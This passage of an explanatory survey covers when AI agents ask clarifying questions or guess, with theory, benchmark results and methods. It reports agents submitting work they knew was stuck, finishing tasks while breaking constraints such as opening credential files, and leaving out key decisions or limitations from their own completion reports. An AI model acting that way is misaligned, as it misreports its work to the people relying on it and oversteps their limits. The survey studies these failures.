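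Later work tried to reduce unnecessary questions and relax the need for similar cases. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac had the model use earlier examples to reason about the ambiguity before it chose the plausible actions. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), Zhao, Simmons and colleagues had a robot adjust its limit during use, based on a human expert's answers, so that it could ask more often when the expert's behaviour changed.

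### Learning from a mentor when one mistake is fatal

An average error rate is little comfort if a single error can't be repaired. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that has to get through $T$ steps without a catastrophe. At each step, it sees a situation $x_t$ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability that the agent's action avoids catastrophe at step $t$, and $\mu_t^m$ the same probability for the mentor's action. The agent's regret is the difference between the two chances of getting through all the steps:

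$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^m - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. To make learning possible, Plaut and colleagues assume that similar situations call for similar actions. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance $d$, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most $Kd$, for some constant $K$.

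Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps at which the agent asks falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of steps, $T$, grows. This means that in some environments the agent is almost certain to meet catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. To rule this out, the agent would have to keep asking at a rate that never falls to zero.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. An agent that asks too rarely never asks about most sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time.

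For example, with a million steps, 10,000 equal sections, 1,000 questions and $K$ = 1, at least 9,000 sections get no question, so the agent chooses the wrong action in about 45% of steps. Each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, but 450,000 of them leave the agent with a chance of about 1 in 77,000 of avoiding it. With a million sections instead of 10,000, each risk would be so small that the agent would have a good chance of avoiding catastrophe even if it were wrong at every step.

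The agent can avoid this result if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the possible policies include every combination of actions. If the mentor approves payments below some unknown limit and refuses the rest, the dimension is 1, because no such policy refuses one payment and approves a larger one. In the proof above, the dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without bound. If the dimension is finite and the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places, the agent's regret and its rate of asking can both fall to zero. A stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension, gives the same result even if an adversary chooses the situations.

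Their algorithm asks the mentor for help at random times to learn which of the possible policies fits the mentor's behaviour, which keeps mistakes rare. It also asks whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the algorithm's proposed action, which keeps the risk from each mistake small. The algorithm doesn't need to estimate its own chance of being right, but it does need the set of possible policies and a way to recognise when two situations are similar.

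The rate of asking can fall very slowly. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the bound on the rate shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the bound after a million steps is 0.1 for $n$ = 1 but 0.72 for $n$ = 10. Halving the bound for $n$ = 10 would take about four trillion times as many steps. The algorithm may ask less often than the bound allows, but the bound guarantees little for an agent whose situations take hundreds of numbers to describe.

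### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that has many models of how the world works and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It considers a set of the more probable models and chooses the policy whose worst result across that set is best. This makes it less dependent on the most probable models, and a larger set makes it more pessimistic. It can also defer to a mentor.

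Suppose the agent with the two accounts gives a probability of 0.9 to a model in which the accounts match with probability 0.99, and 0.1 to a model in which they match with probability 0.5. The average probability of a match is 0.941, just above the limit of 0.933, so an ordinary agent would merge the accounts without asking. A pessimistic agent compares the worst result of each action across both models. Merging loses 10 on average under the second model, while asking gains at least 3 under either, so the agent asks.

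Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event of a kind that hasn't happened before. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. This doesn't contradict the result about constant asking, because they assume that the agent's initial models include the true model of the world. Plaut and colleagues consider that assumption demanding, and the calculations are impractical in complex environments. Carey's faulty agent wouldn't satisfy the assumption, because every model it has contains the sign error, and it would go ahead even if it acted on the worst of them.

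## What current agents do when information is missing

An agent can't decide whether to ask or guess until it notices that something is missing. In tests from 2026, the best agents found most gaps when told to ask, but hardly ever asked when merely allowed to. They were also not very good at telling which missing facts mattered.

### Tasks that an agent can't solve by guessing

Elfeki and colleagues built HiL-Bench to distinguish agents that ask from agents that guess well. They took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could already solve, and annotators introduced three to five gaps into each. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", but "quick" is never defined. Another is about schools in northern California but names schools in the south of the state.

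The agent's files don't contain the answers, so it has to get them from a question tool. A language model in the tool compares each question with a list of the missing information. If the question is about an item on the list, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise it returns only "irrelevant question". Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if models without the tool passed it at most 5% of the time, so lucky guesses can have little effect on the scores.

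They rate an agent's questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision, $P$, is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap. Recall, $R$, is the share of the gaps that the agent resolves. Ask-F1 is low if either of them is low:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose a task has five gaps. One agent asks 50 questions, and four of them resolve a gap each. Its precision is 4/50 = 0.08 and its recall is 4/5 = 0.8, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88 = 0.145. Another agent asks four questions and resolves three gaps. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its Ask-F1 is 0.667.

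Ask-F1 weighs questions against gaps the same way for every task, whereas in the theory the right balance depends on the costs. If resolving a gap is worth 30 and a question costs 10, as in the running example, the agent that asks 50 questions loses 380 and the agent that asks four gains 50. But if a question costs only 0.5, the agent that asks 50 gains 95 and the agent that asks four gains 88.

The table shows the April 2026 results as the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three runs (pass@3).

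| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |

These scores are low partly because an agent has to find every gap in a task to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 62% of the gaps in the database tasks, which have four gaps on average. If it had an independent 62% chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve all four in 0.62⁴ = 15% of runs, and in at least one of three runs 38% of the time. Its actual score was also 38%, though the match is partly luck. The same calculation gives less than 1% for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 17%.

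In such tasks, each answer is useful only if the agent also gets the others. An agent that values each question separately will therefore ask too few questions, just as the one-step rule stopped after a single old report.

The two GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing, and GPT-5.3-Codex resolved only 15% of the gaps in the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed, but in 45% of what Elfeki and colleagues class as its alignment failures, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. The agents with the broken search tool behaved similarly when they called the results useless and kept searching.

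On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but solved the most tasks. Its Ask-F1 was low because only 28% of its questions were relevant. Whether it would be the best or the worst of the four to work with depends on how much the irrelevant questions would bother the person answering them.

### Higher scores by December 2026

Newer models do much better. On the test's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 ranked first in December 2026 with 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 second with 77.3%, and GPT-6 Astra eighth with 65.3%.

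These figures are almost certainly pass@3 rather than Ask-F1, because they correspond to whole numbers of tasks (79.67% is 239 out of 300) and their margins of error match those expected when each task is scored as pass or fail.

The leaderboard's current scores are harder to compare with the results from April. Its explanatory text is older than its ranking and still lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with 24% across both kinds of task. That matches the paper, but the same model's score in the ranking is now 38.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has similarly risen from about 20% to 35.3%, while GPT-5.3-Codex is still at about 4%. The reason for these changes isn't clear, so it is safer to compare models within the current ranking, where the best score is about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6.

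The improvement is large, but Pass@3 may overstate how often an agent will ask everything it should, because it allows three runs per task and a person usually runs a task once. A model with a score of 79.7% could succeed in as few as 41% of single runs, since 1 − (1 − 0.412)³ = 0.797, though the figure would be higher if the model tends to succeed on the same tasks each time. Pass@3 also ignores irrelevant questions, so a model can raise its score by asking more questions. And 200 of the 300 tasks are public, so developers may have trained newer models on them.

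Scale Labs also helps the agents by telling each one that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should use the question tool when it can't resolve something from its surroundings. The scores therefore measure how well agents find gaps after being told that they can ask and when to ask.

### Questions before a freelance job

Freelance software developers usually have to find out what the client wants before they start. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each job had paid at least $4,000 in total.

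The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, who knows all the requirements. Another model checks each of the client's replies before the agent sees it. When the agent decides it knows enough, the conversation ends and the test continues in two separate runs. In one, the agent writes the software, which has to pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, to show whether it understood the requirements. The runs are separate because those questions could reveal something the agent hadn't asked about.

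Of nine models, GPT-6 Astra did best. It delivered working software on 67% of the tasks and scored 87.5% on the questions about requirements. Li and colleagues also tested two weaker models without a client and with the full requirements:

| Model | No contact with the client | Could question the client | Had the full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

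Asking questions recovered 62% of the loss from missing requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The agents could ask unlimited questions without a score penalty, so they should have kept asking as long as any answer might change the software. Each model stopped asking too early, misunderstood some of the answers, or both.

Misunderstanding seems to be the smaller problem. When the client had fully explained a requirement missing from the original request, the nine models still got it wrong in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases. These errors matter because code for a requirement passed its tests only 34–68% of the time when the model had described that requirement incorrectly, compared with 86–91% when it had described it correctly.

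SWE-Clar mainly measures whether agents ask good questions and know when they have asked enough. It reveals little about whether they notice missing information unprompted, because their instructions require them to clarify critical details, such as how the client will run the software and what it should produce.

### When nothing looks missing

How easily an agent notices a gap depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes six incomplete versions of each of 48 complete tasks, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. For example, a task might name a file without specifying what to do with it, ask for a sales report without naming the authoritative data source, or leave out a rule against reading certain records.

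Huang and colleagues tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and tools. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. They judged every version by the requirements of the complete task. The table shows average results when the information was missing altogether. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes.

| What was missing | Finished the work | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Tokens per run |
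|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

A missing goal is hard for an agent to overlook, and agents often stop when they don't have one. When context is missing, agents can search for it, and they used 55% more tokens than on the complete tasks. When the context was ambiguous, they used 69% more and still succeeded only 28% of the time. They probably used some of those extra tokens to compare data sources when one question would have settled which to use.

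A missing constraint is different because the task description still looks complete, which gives the agent no reason for doubt. The agents finished as much work as before, but no run that finished the work also kept to the constraints. An agent can't fairly be blamed for breaking a rule that nobody told it, but its own doubt gives little protection here. Some of the forbidden actions, such as opening a file of credentials, should perhaps prompt an agent to ask for permission even if no rule mentions them.

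Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. When an agent asked a question, they replaced its result with the average for the same model and harness on the complete task. By this estimate, answers would raise the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, from 19.4% to 29.1% when the context is missing, and from zero to only 3.2% when a constraint is missing. The true gains could be smaller, because the method treats an answer received partway through the work as if the agent had known it from the start.

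How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the same five models, agents asked in 26.6% of runs on incomplete tasks with a harness called NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. How often a model asks questions in one product may therefore not reliably predict how often it will ask in another.

### Right answers from unresolved guesses

In most test results, an agent that guesses correctly looks the same as one that asked. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) checked how often this happens. It tested agents that receive video from a person's smart glasses and carry out that person's requests on simulated shopping, video and map websites. In 28 of the tasks, the request could refer to more than one thing in view. For example, the wearer might ask for a product like "this one" when several products are on the table.

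Each of six models asked a human on at most one of 28 tasks, although asking would have supplied the missing information and used only one of the agent's 20 steps. The models still succeeded on 39% to 82% of the tasks.

Chen and colleagues reviewed all 78 successes by the four most successful models in the main comparison, checking what each agent knew when it made its choice. In 69, at least two readings of the request were still open and called for different choices. In three, the agent had an answer from the user, and in another three it had enough evidence without one. The last three were unclear.

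Whether an agent should guess depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded on 23 of the 28 tasks (82%). If a mistake means a loss of 100 and a question means a loss of 10, an agent with an 18% chance of error should ask, because guessing has an expected loss of 18. But if the mistake is a wrong item in a shopping basket, which the user can swap for a loss of 25, guessing has an expected loss of only 4.5 and is the better choice.

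Under the test's scoring, though, the agents should nearly always have asked. A wrong item meant failure, while a question took only one step, and GPT-6.1 Terra used about ten of its 20 steps on an average task. The model is capable of asking, since it scores 68% on the HiL-Bench leaderboard, where it can hardly pass a task without doing so. One likely reason for the difference is that HiL-Bench instructs agents to ask when they can't resolve something, while the EgoUseBench prompt only lists asking among the available actions. The tasks also differ, and an ambiguity may be harder to notice in a video than in a database.

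### Asking about what matters

*From Questions to Decisions* presents Ask2Decide, a test whose 43 tasks include routing vehicles and rostering nurses. The operator has facts that the agent's records lack, but only some of them would change the agent's plan. A solver, a program that finds the best plan for a fully specified problem, works out how much each fact matters.

Let $\theta_0$ be the problem without a particular fact and $\theta_1$ the problem with it. The loss $\ell(x,\theta)$ of a plan $x$ is 0 if the plan is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. The regret of not knowing the fact is

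$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell(x,\theta_0),\; \ell(x,\theta_1)\}.$$

Regret here is the loss that could still result from even the safest plan. If the same plan is best whatever the missing fact turns out to be, the regret is zero and the fact isn't worth asking about.

Regret resembles the value of perfect information but uses no probabilities. In the running example, the agent could lose 100 with either choice of quarters, so the regret is 100, while the value of an answer is 30. For the question of whether customers' names will reach outsiders, the regret is also 100, because an agent that leaves the names out can lose at most 100, but the value of an answer is 50. Regret therefore can't show which question is more urgent. Both measures are zero for the question of which office the person works in, and whenever one measure is zero, so is the other, as long as the agent considers both possibilities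 at least slightly probable.

A fact can affect the result without affecting the decision. In one task, the agent plans a blend of sweets. The day's true glucose syrup price lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the agent loses nothing by not knowing it. The price of maltose does change the best blend.

The importance of a fact can also depend on what else the agent knows. In a task with two vehicles, one hidden fact is that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00. The regret of not knowing this is 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. For another hidden fact, a 25-minute limit on rides, the regret instead rises from zero to 0.141. An agent that ranks its questions only once, at the start, can therefore ask the wrong ones.

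The researchers paired some of the facts with similar ones that don't change the best plan, to test whether agents can tell useful facts from useless ones. For example, they paired vehicle 1's deadline with a requirement that vehicle 2 be back by 10:40. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so an agent can't learn all the facts by asking whether there are any other constraints.

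The agents knew that somebody would carry out their first plan and that they should ask before submitting it. The table shows what they had learned when they submitted the plan and how often it was infeasible (impossible to carry out).

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Relevant facts learned | Irrelevant lookalikes learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
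| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the same models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were infeasible. Most of the failures therefore came from missing information rather than poor planning.

The three models that asked regularly learned relevant facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than lookalikes. With 43 tasks, the uncertainty about each difference is larger than the difference itself. On the 17 large tasks with proven best plans, the preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there, more than on the smaller tasks, but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the lookalikes.

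The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because the solver already has the facts. Before asking, an agent can't tell whether vehicle 2's deadline is 10:40 or 9:00, and the earlier deadline might well change the plan. A question can therefore be worth asking even if the answer turns out not to matter. But the agents also had a solver, so they could have drafted a plan and tested which changes would break it to find which questions to ask first.

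### People leave things out of their replies

Ask2Decide also provides rare data on how people answer an agent. In 79 sessions, nineteen participants played the operator and could see the hidden facts. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. A language model with ordinary instructions to play the operator omitted the fact 7% of the time.

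Some agents act first and rely on the user to correct them, which works less well when more information is missing. If there are only two options, such as fiscal and calendar quarters, the agent can switch to the other one when the user says "that's wrong." The same reply is less useful when any of five unknown facts could have spoiled the plan, because it doesn't identify what the agent should change.

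However, on the 22 tasks that people also played, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan was infeasible 48.5% of the time with the simulated operator and 32.9% of the time with people, so the simulated operator wasn't easier to work with in every respect. After up to two revisions, the rates fell to 6.1% and 7.6%. The participants may also differ from real dispatchers or ward managers, who know the facts from their own work and have more to lose from a bad plan.

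For the main results, the researchers used another simulated operator, adjusted to answer more like the participants. It left out the correcting fact 48% of the time. The simulated people in HiL-Bench and SWE-Clar are more helpful. One gives the exact answer to any relevant question, and the other's replies are checked by a second model for accuracy and completeness. Agents may therefore do somewhat worse with real people than they do on those tests.

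Final results can also hide how poorly an agent asked questions. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, and its average loss fell from 0.98 on the first plan to 0.62 after the operator had rejected its plans. The other three models began with losses between 0.60 and 0.82 and all ended between 0.42 and 0.45. A test that scores only the last plan gives an agent little credit for asking good questions that spare the operator two bad plans.

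### Claude Code in everyday use

Tests use tasks that somebody designed to have gaps, so they can't show how often agents ask in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some data on this from Claude Code. The company had Claude classify why the agent stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns, and why people interrupted it in a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common reasons for stopping were:

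| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the 13% are clarifying questions in the narrow sense, though an agent that offers a choice between approaches is often asking for a preference too. The last two reasons concern access and permission.

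The interruptions hint at what the agent should have asked. The most common reason for them, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of this must have been information Claude could have requested earlier, but the data don't show how much, or whether Claude had any sign that it was missing.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, as it should if harder tasks leave more in doubt. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

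Claude asks more often on complex tasks, but this is weak evidence of good judgement. A complex task has more places where information can be missing, so even an agent that asked at random points might ask more often. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, and the models have changed since.

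People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to replace routine approvals with corrections when something goes wrong, which works best if mistakes are easy to undo. Most mistakes probably are, since only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible in a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude.

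### Theory and behaviour compared

The table compares what agents should do under the theory with what they did, and includes some results from earlier sections. The results come from different models, so a failure in one row may not apply to the newest models.

| What the theory recommends | What agents did | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask when guessing has a higher expected loss than a question costs | Six models asked on at most one of 28 ambiguous requests, although a question took one step of 20 (Chen and colleagues). With instructions to ask, the best model solved 79.7% of tasks that it could hardly pass otherwise (Scale Labs). | Mainly when instructed |
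| Ask about facts that could change the decision | Three models learned 39–52% of relevant facts and 32–41% of irrelevant ones (*From Questions to Decisions*). | Weakly |
| Keep asking while another answer is worth more than it costs | With unlimited free questions, two models solved 26 and 32 percentage points fewer tasks than with full requirements (Li and colleagues). | Partly |
| Stop searching when another search isn't worth its cost | After five useless results, five of seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions (Zhang and colleagues). | No |
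| Ask before the first action that depends on the answer and is hard to undo | The two models that asked did so 43% and 50% of the way through on average (Gulati and colleagues). Three newer models always checked a visible second record and never went ahead with an irreversible action (Zhao and colleagues). | Increasingly, if the gap is visible |
| Require less certainty for actions that can be undone | Agents that had held back acted more often when told that they could undo the action (Zhao and colleagues). | Yes |
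| Ask more when more is in doubt | Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest (Anthropic). | Yes, but the evidence is weak |
| Use probabilities that match the rate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished coding work a 73% chance of being correct, and 35% of it was (Kaddour and colleagues). | No |
| Don't rely on the agent's own doubt to enforce limits on its actions | When a task left out a constraint, agents finished 77.5% of the work but kept to the constraints in only 4.7% of runs (Huang and colleagues). | The result supports the advice |

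## Methods for making agents ask at the right point

Developers can give a language-model agent a better rule than "ask when unsure" in three main ways. They can have a program around the model calculate whether a question is worth asking, write a prompt that specifies when to ask, or train the model with rewards for good questions. All three require somebody to supply information, such as the loss from a mistake or a list of what is missing.

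### A calculation before every question

Dong and colleagues' method calculates the value of information while the agent works, without any training. The designer supplies the possible intents, the available actions, a score for each action under each intent, and a penalty for asking a question. The language model gives each intent a probability and suggests a few questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no. For each question, it predicts the user's answer under each intent, then re-estimates the probabilities as if the user had given that answer. The program works out how much each question would raise the expected score and subtracts the penalty. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is above zero, and otherwise acts.

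One test combines two guessing games. A right guess among 100 animals earns 1 point, a right diagnosis among 15 diseases earns 10, and each question deducts 0.05. In one diagnosis, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine answers. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold would have stopped there and been wrong. With 10 points at stake and a 10% chance of error, more information could be worth up to 1 point. The program estimated that the next question was worth 0.70 points, so it continued. After 13 answers, the model rated constipation most likely, and the program stopped because the best remaining question was worth 0.04 points, less than the 0.05 deducted for asking it.

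In an animal-guessing game, the program stopped after eight answers and correctly guessed an alpaca, although the model was only 55% confident. The threshold agent would have asked nine more questions before making the same guess.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on these two games, flight recommendations and online shopping. They report that it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With GPT-4.1, it asked 1.5 questions on average and chose flights as well as an agent that always asked four.

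The method's largest reported lead was 1.36 points, in the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. These scores appear to be totals for ten animal games and one diagnosis, so a perfect score before costs would be 20. The paper's detailed results for the same model, games and cost show a much smaller lead, 4.05 to 3.79, over a simple prompt that lets the model decide when to stop asking. With GPT-4.1, however, the method scored 9.07 and that prompt only 2.89.

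The method did worse when the penalty for asking was high. At a penalty of 0.10 per question, Gemini scored 1.38 with the method and 2.28 with a confidence threshold. At 0.20, it scored −0.96 with the method, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. Under this method an agent asks only when it expects to gain, so an agent with accurate probabilities would expect to do at least as well as by acting at once. Gemini must therefore have overestimated the value of its questions.

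The animal games show how large the overestimates can be. After one answer, the model was 5% confident of its best guess. The simulated answers were yes, no and maybe, and a question with three possible answers can at most triple the chance of a right guess. The next question was therefore worth at most 0.10, but the program valued it at 0.26. (The confidence came from a separate prompt, so the two numbers needn't agree.)

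This error may have helped. If all 100 animals are equally likely, a question that halves the list raises the chance of a right guess from 1% to 2%, so it is worth 0.01. An accurate program that looked only one question ahead would not accept a 0.05 penalty to ask it, and would guess at random. With GPT-4.1, the inaccurate program asked 11 questions per animal and was right 74% of the time, which easily outweighed the penalty for asking them. More accurate probabilities could make this agent worse unless the program also looked further ahead.

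An office agent would also need somebody to supply the scores, such as the loss of 100 for the wrong quarters.

### Counting the values a field can take

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE-Agent, a system that uses the definitions of the agent's tools instead of asking the model for probabilities. For example, a tool for sending text messages has fields for the recipient's number and the message, and the contact list limits which numbers are possible.

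The model drafts one or more tool calls and marks the fields it can't fill in. A completed field gets a certainty of 1, a blank field with $n$ possible values gets $1/n$, and a blank field with unlimited values gets 0.0001. A call's certainty is the product of its fields' certainties. The program scores each question by how much its answer is expected to raise the certainty of the best call, minus 0.5 for each earlier question about the same field. It stops asking when the best question scores less than a tenth of the current certainty.

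Suppose a user wants to text Maya, who has a home number and a work number. The agent's certainty about which number to use is 0.5 and an answer would raise it to 1, so the question is worth 0.5. The agent asks because this is above the limit of 0.05. If the user replies "her usual one" and the agent still can't tell which that is, a second question is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the agent picks a number and sends the message.

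The penalty prevents nagging, but here it also prevents a reasonable follow-up. The first question about any field carries no penalty, however busy the user is. A correct call always counts as 1, whether the message is about party supplies or a medical result.

Assigning equal probabilities also ignores what the agent knows from context, so fiscal and calendar quarters would each get 0.5 instead of 0.7 and 0.3. A more serious problem is that a completed field counts as certain even if the model guessed, so an agent that silently writes "fiscal" has a certainty of 1 and never asks.

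Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on 716 requests about documents, vehicles, stocks, travel and files. With GPT-4o, it made 59.7% of the required tool calls correctly on ambiguous requests and asked 1.4 questions per task. A prompt that included the tool definitions reached 55.7% with 2.6 questions. On requests with nothing missing, SAGE-Agent still asked 1.1 questions per task, about half as many as the other methods.

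### Writing the program both ways

A coding agent can test whether an answer would matter by writing a program for each possible answer. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this before the agent asks anything. A model lists possible questions with two plausible answers each, then drops those that are irrelevant or already answered in the request. For each remaining question, it writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs, of which there are at least seven.

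An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for an answer produce it, which reduces the effect of bugs. The method keeps a question if its two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input. The model then chooses among the remaining questions one at a time, taking earlier answers into account, and asks at most five.

This test directly applies the principle that a question is worth asking only if its answer could change what the agent does. A question about the quarterly figures would pass, because the two versions of the report contain different numbers, but one about the person's office would fail. The test doesn't estimate how likely each answer is or how bad a wrong guess would be, so a question about a rare formatting difference passes as easily as one about deleting data.

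Fang and colleagues compared the questions asked with a list of those the tasks required. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does, averaged 41.2% across four models, compared with 27.3% for the best alternative. The finished code improved much less. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.3% of programs passed their tests, compared with 56.1% for the next-best method, and with GPT-5.5 the figures were 64.6% and 64.0%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 328 tasks, which would make these leads four programs and two programs. Either many of the extra questions concerned behaviour that the tests didn't check, or the models often failed to use the answers.

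Fang and colleagues also built a version for Claude Code that reviews choices after the agent has written the code. In a demonstration, somebody asked the agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format. The agent reported that it had finished, but Brotli needed a newer version of another package than the project required, so some users would silently go without it. The review flagged this and four other choices. Across 40 small tasks, the review listed 262 decisions, 116 of which were missing from the agent's own reports. Asking afterwards is reasonable when nobody uses the code yet, but it is too late for an action such as a payment.

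### Instructions to ask

A prompt takes much less compute than six programs per question. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents improve with better instructions on HiL-Bench, whose tasks can't be solved without asking. They used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5, and similar products with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.1. With default settings, the agents rarely asked, partly because some of the products discourage questions once the agent starts writing code.

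The researchers then added a guide on when and how to ask, reminders in the system prompt, and a new question tool. In the most effective wording for Codex, they told the agent that it "MUST ask" and would fail otherwise, and forbade it to infer missing requirements from existing code. The share of tasks Codex solved in at least one of three runs rose from 7% to 53%, and the number of questions it asked per run rose from 0.5 to 4.7.

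Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per run under the same wording and solved 12% of tasks. According to the article's summary, tuning raised its solve rate from 3% to 15%. The 15% may be its best result with any wording, but Trinh and colleagues don't explain why it differs from the 12%. Claude Code responded better to the ban on inference than to the stronger command to ask, while the ban alone didn't help Codex. A prompt that works for one agent therefore has to be tested again on another.

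These instructions are also better suited to the test than to ordinary work. HiL-Bench does not penalize an agent for asking without searching first, but in the shared-drive example, two searches before asking lowered the expected cost from 10 to 8.90. An agent following the no-inference rule would lose that saving and ask about things its user had already written down.

Developers' general rules are more balanced. Anthropic's constitution also discourages unnecessary questions, and the trip-booking example in OpenAI's *Model Spec* lets the user correct several assumptions in one reply. But these rules leave the model to decide which doubts to raise, and the HiL-Dynamics results suggest that models will decide differently.

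### A separate checker

An agent that is busy writing code may overlook what the request leaves out. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, therefore use a second agent to review what the coding agent is about to do and request clarification if something is missing. The system scored 69.4% on a version of SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software repairs) with details removed from the instructions.

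Fang and colleagues tested the same idea on shorter programming tasks and found a small benefit. With the checker, the system asked 24% of the necessary questions, compared with 19% for a single agent that decided for itself. However, only 33% of the questions it asked were necessary, compared with 42% for the single agent. The share of correct programs rose by 1.2 percentage points with GPT-5.5 and fell by 0.6 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

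In that test, the checker and the coder used the same model. Such a checker can help when the coder overlooked a gap while working on other parts of the task, but if the model treats "quarterly" as unambiguously meaning fiscal quarters, both agents will miss the ambiguity. A checker also needs some measure of importance, or it will report every gap it finds.

### Rewards for finding gaps

Training can change how a model behaves without a long prompt or extra computation during the task. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Scale Labs used this method to train Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, on one type of HiL-Bench task at a time, with 120 tasks per type. It then tested the model on 30 other tasks of each type.

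Ask-F1 gives a single score at the end of a task, which makes it hard for the model to learn which questions helped. The researchers therefore score each question separately, adding 0.3 if it asks about a listed gap and subtracting 0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeated. At the end, they also add the share of listed gaps the model found.

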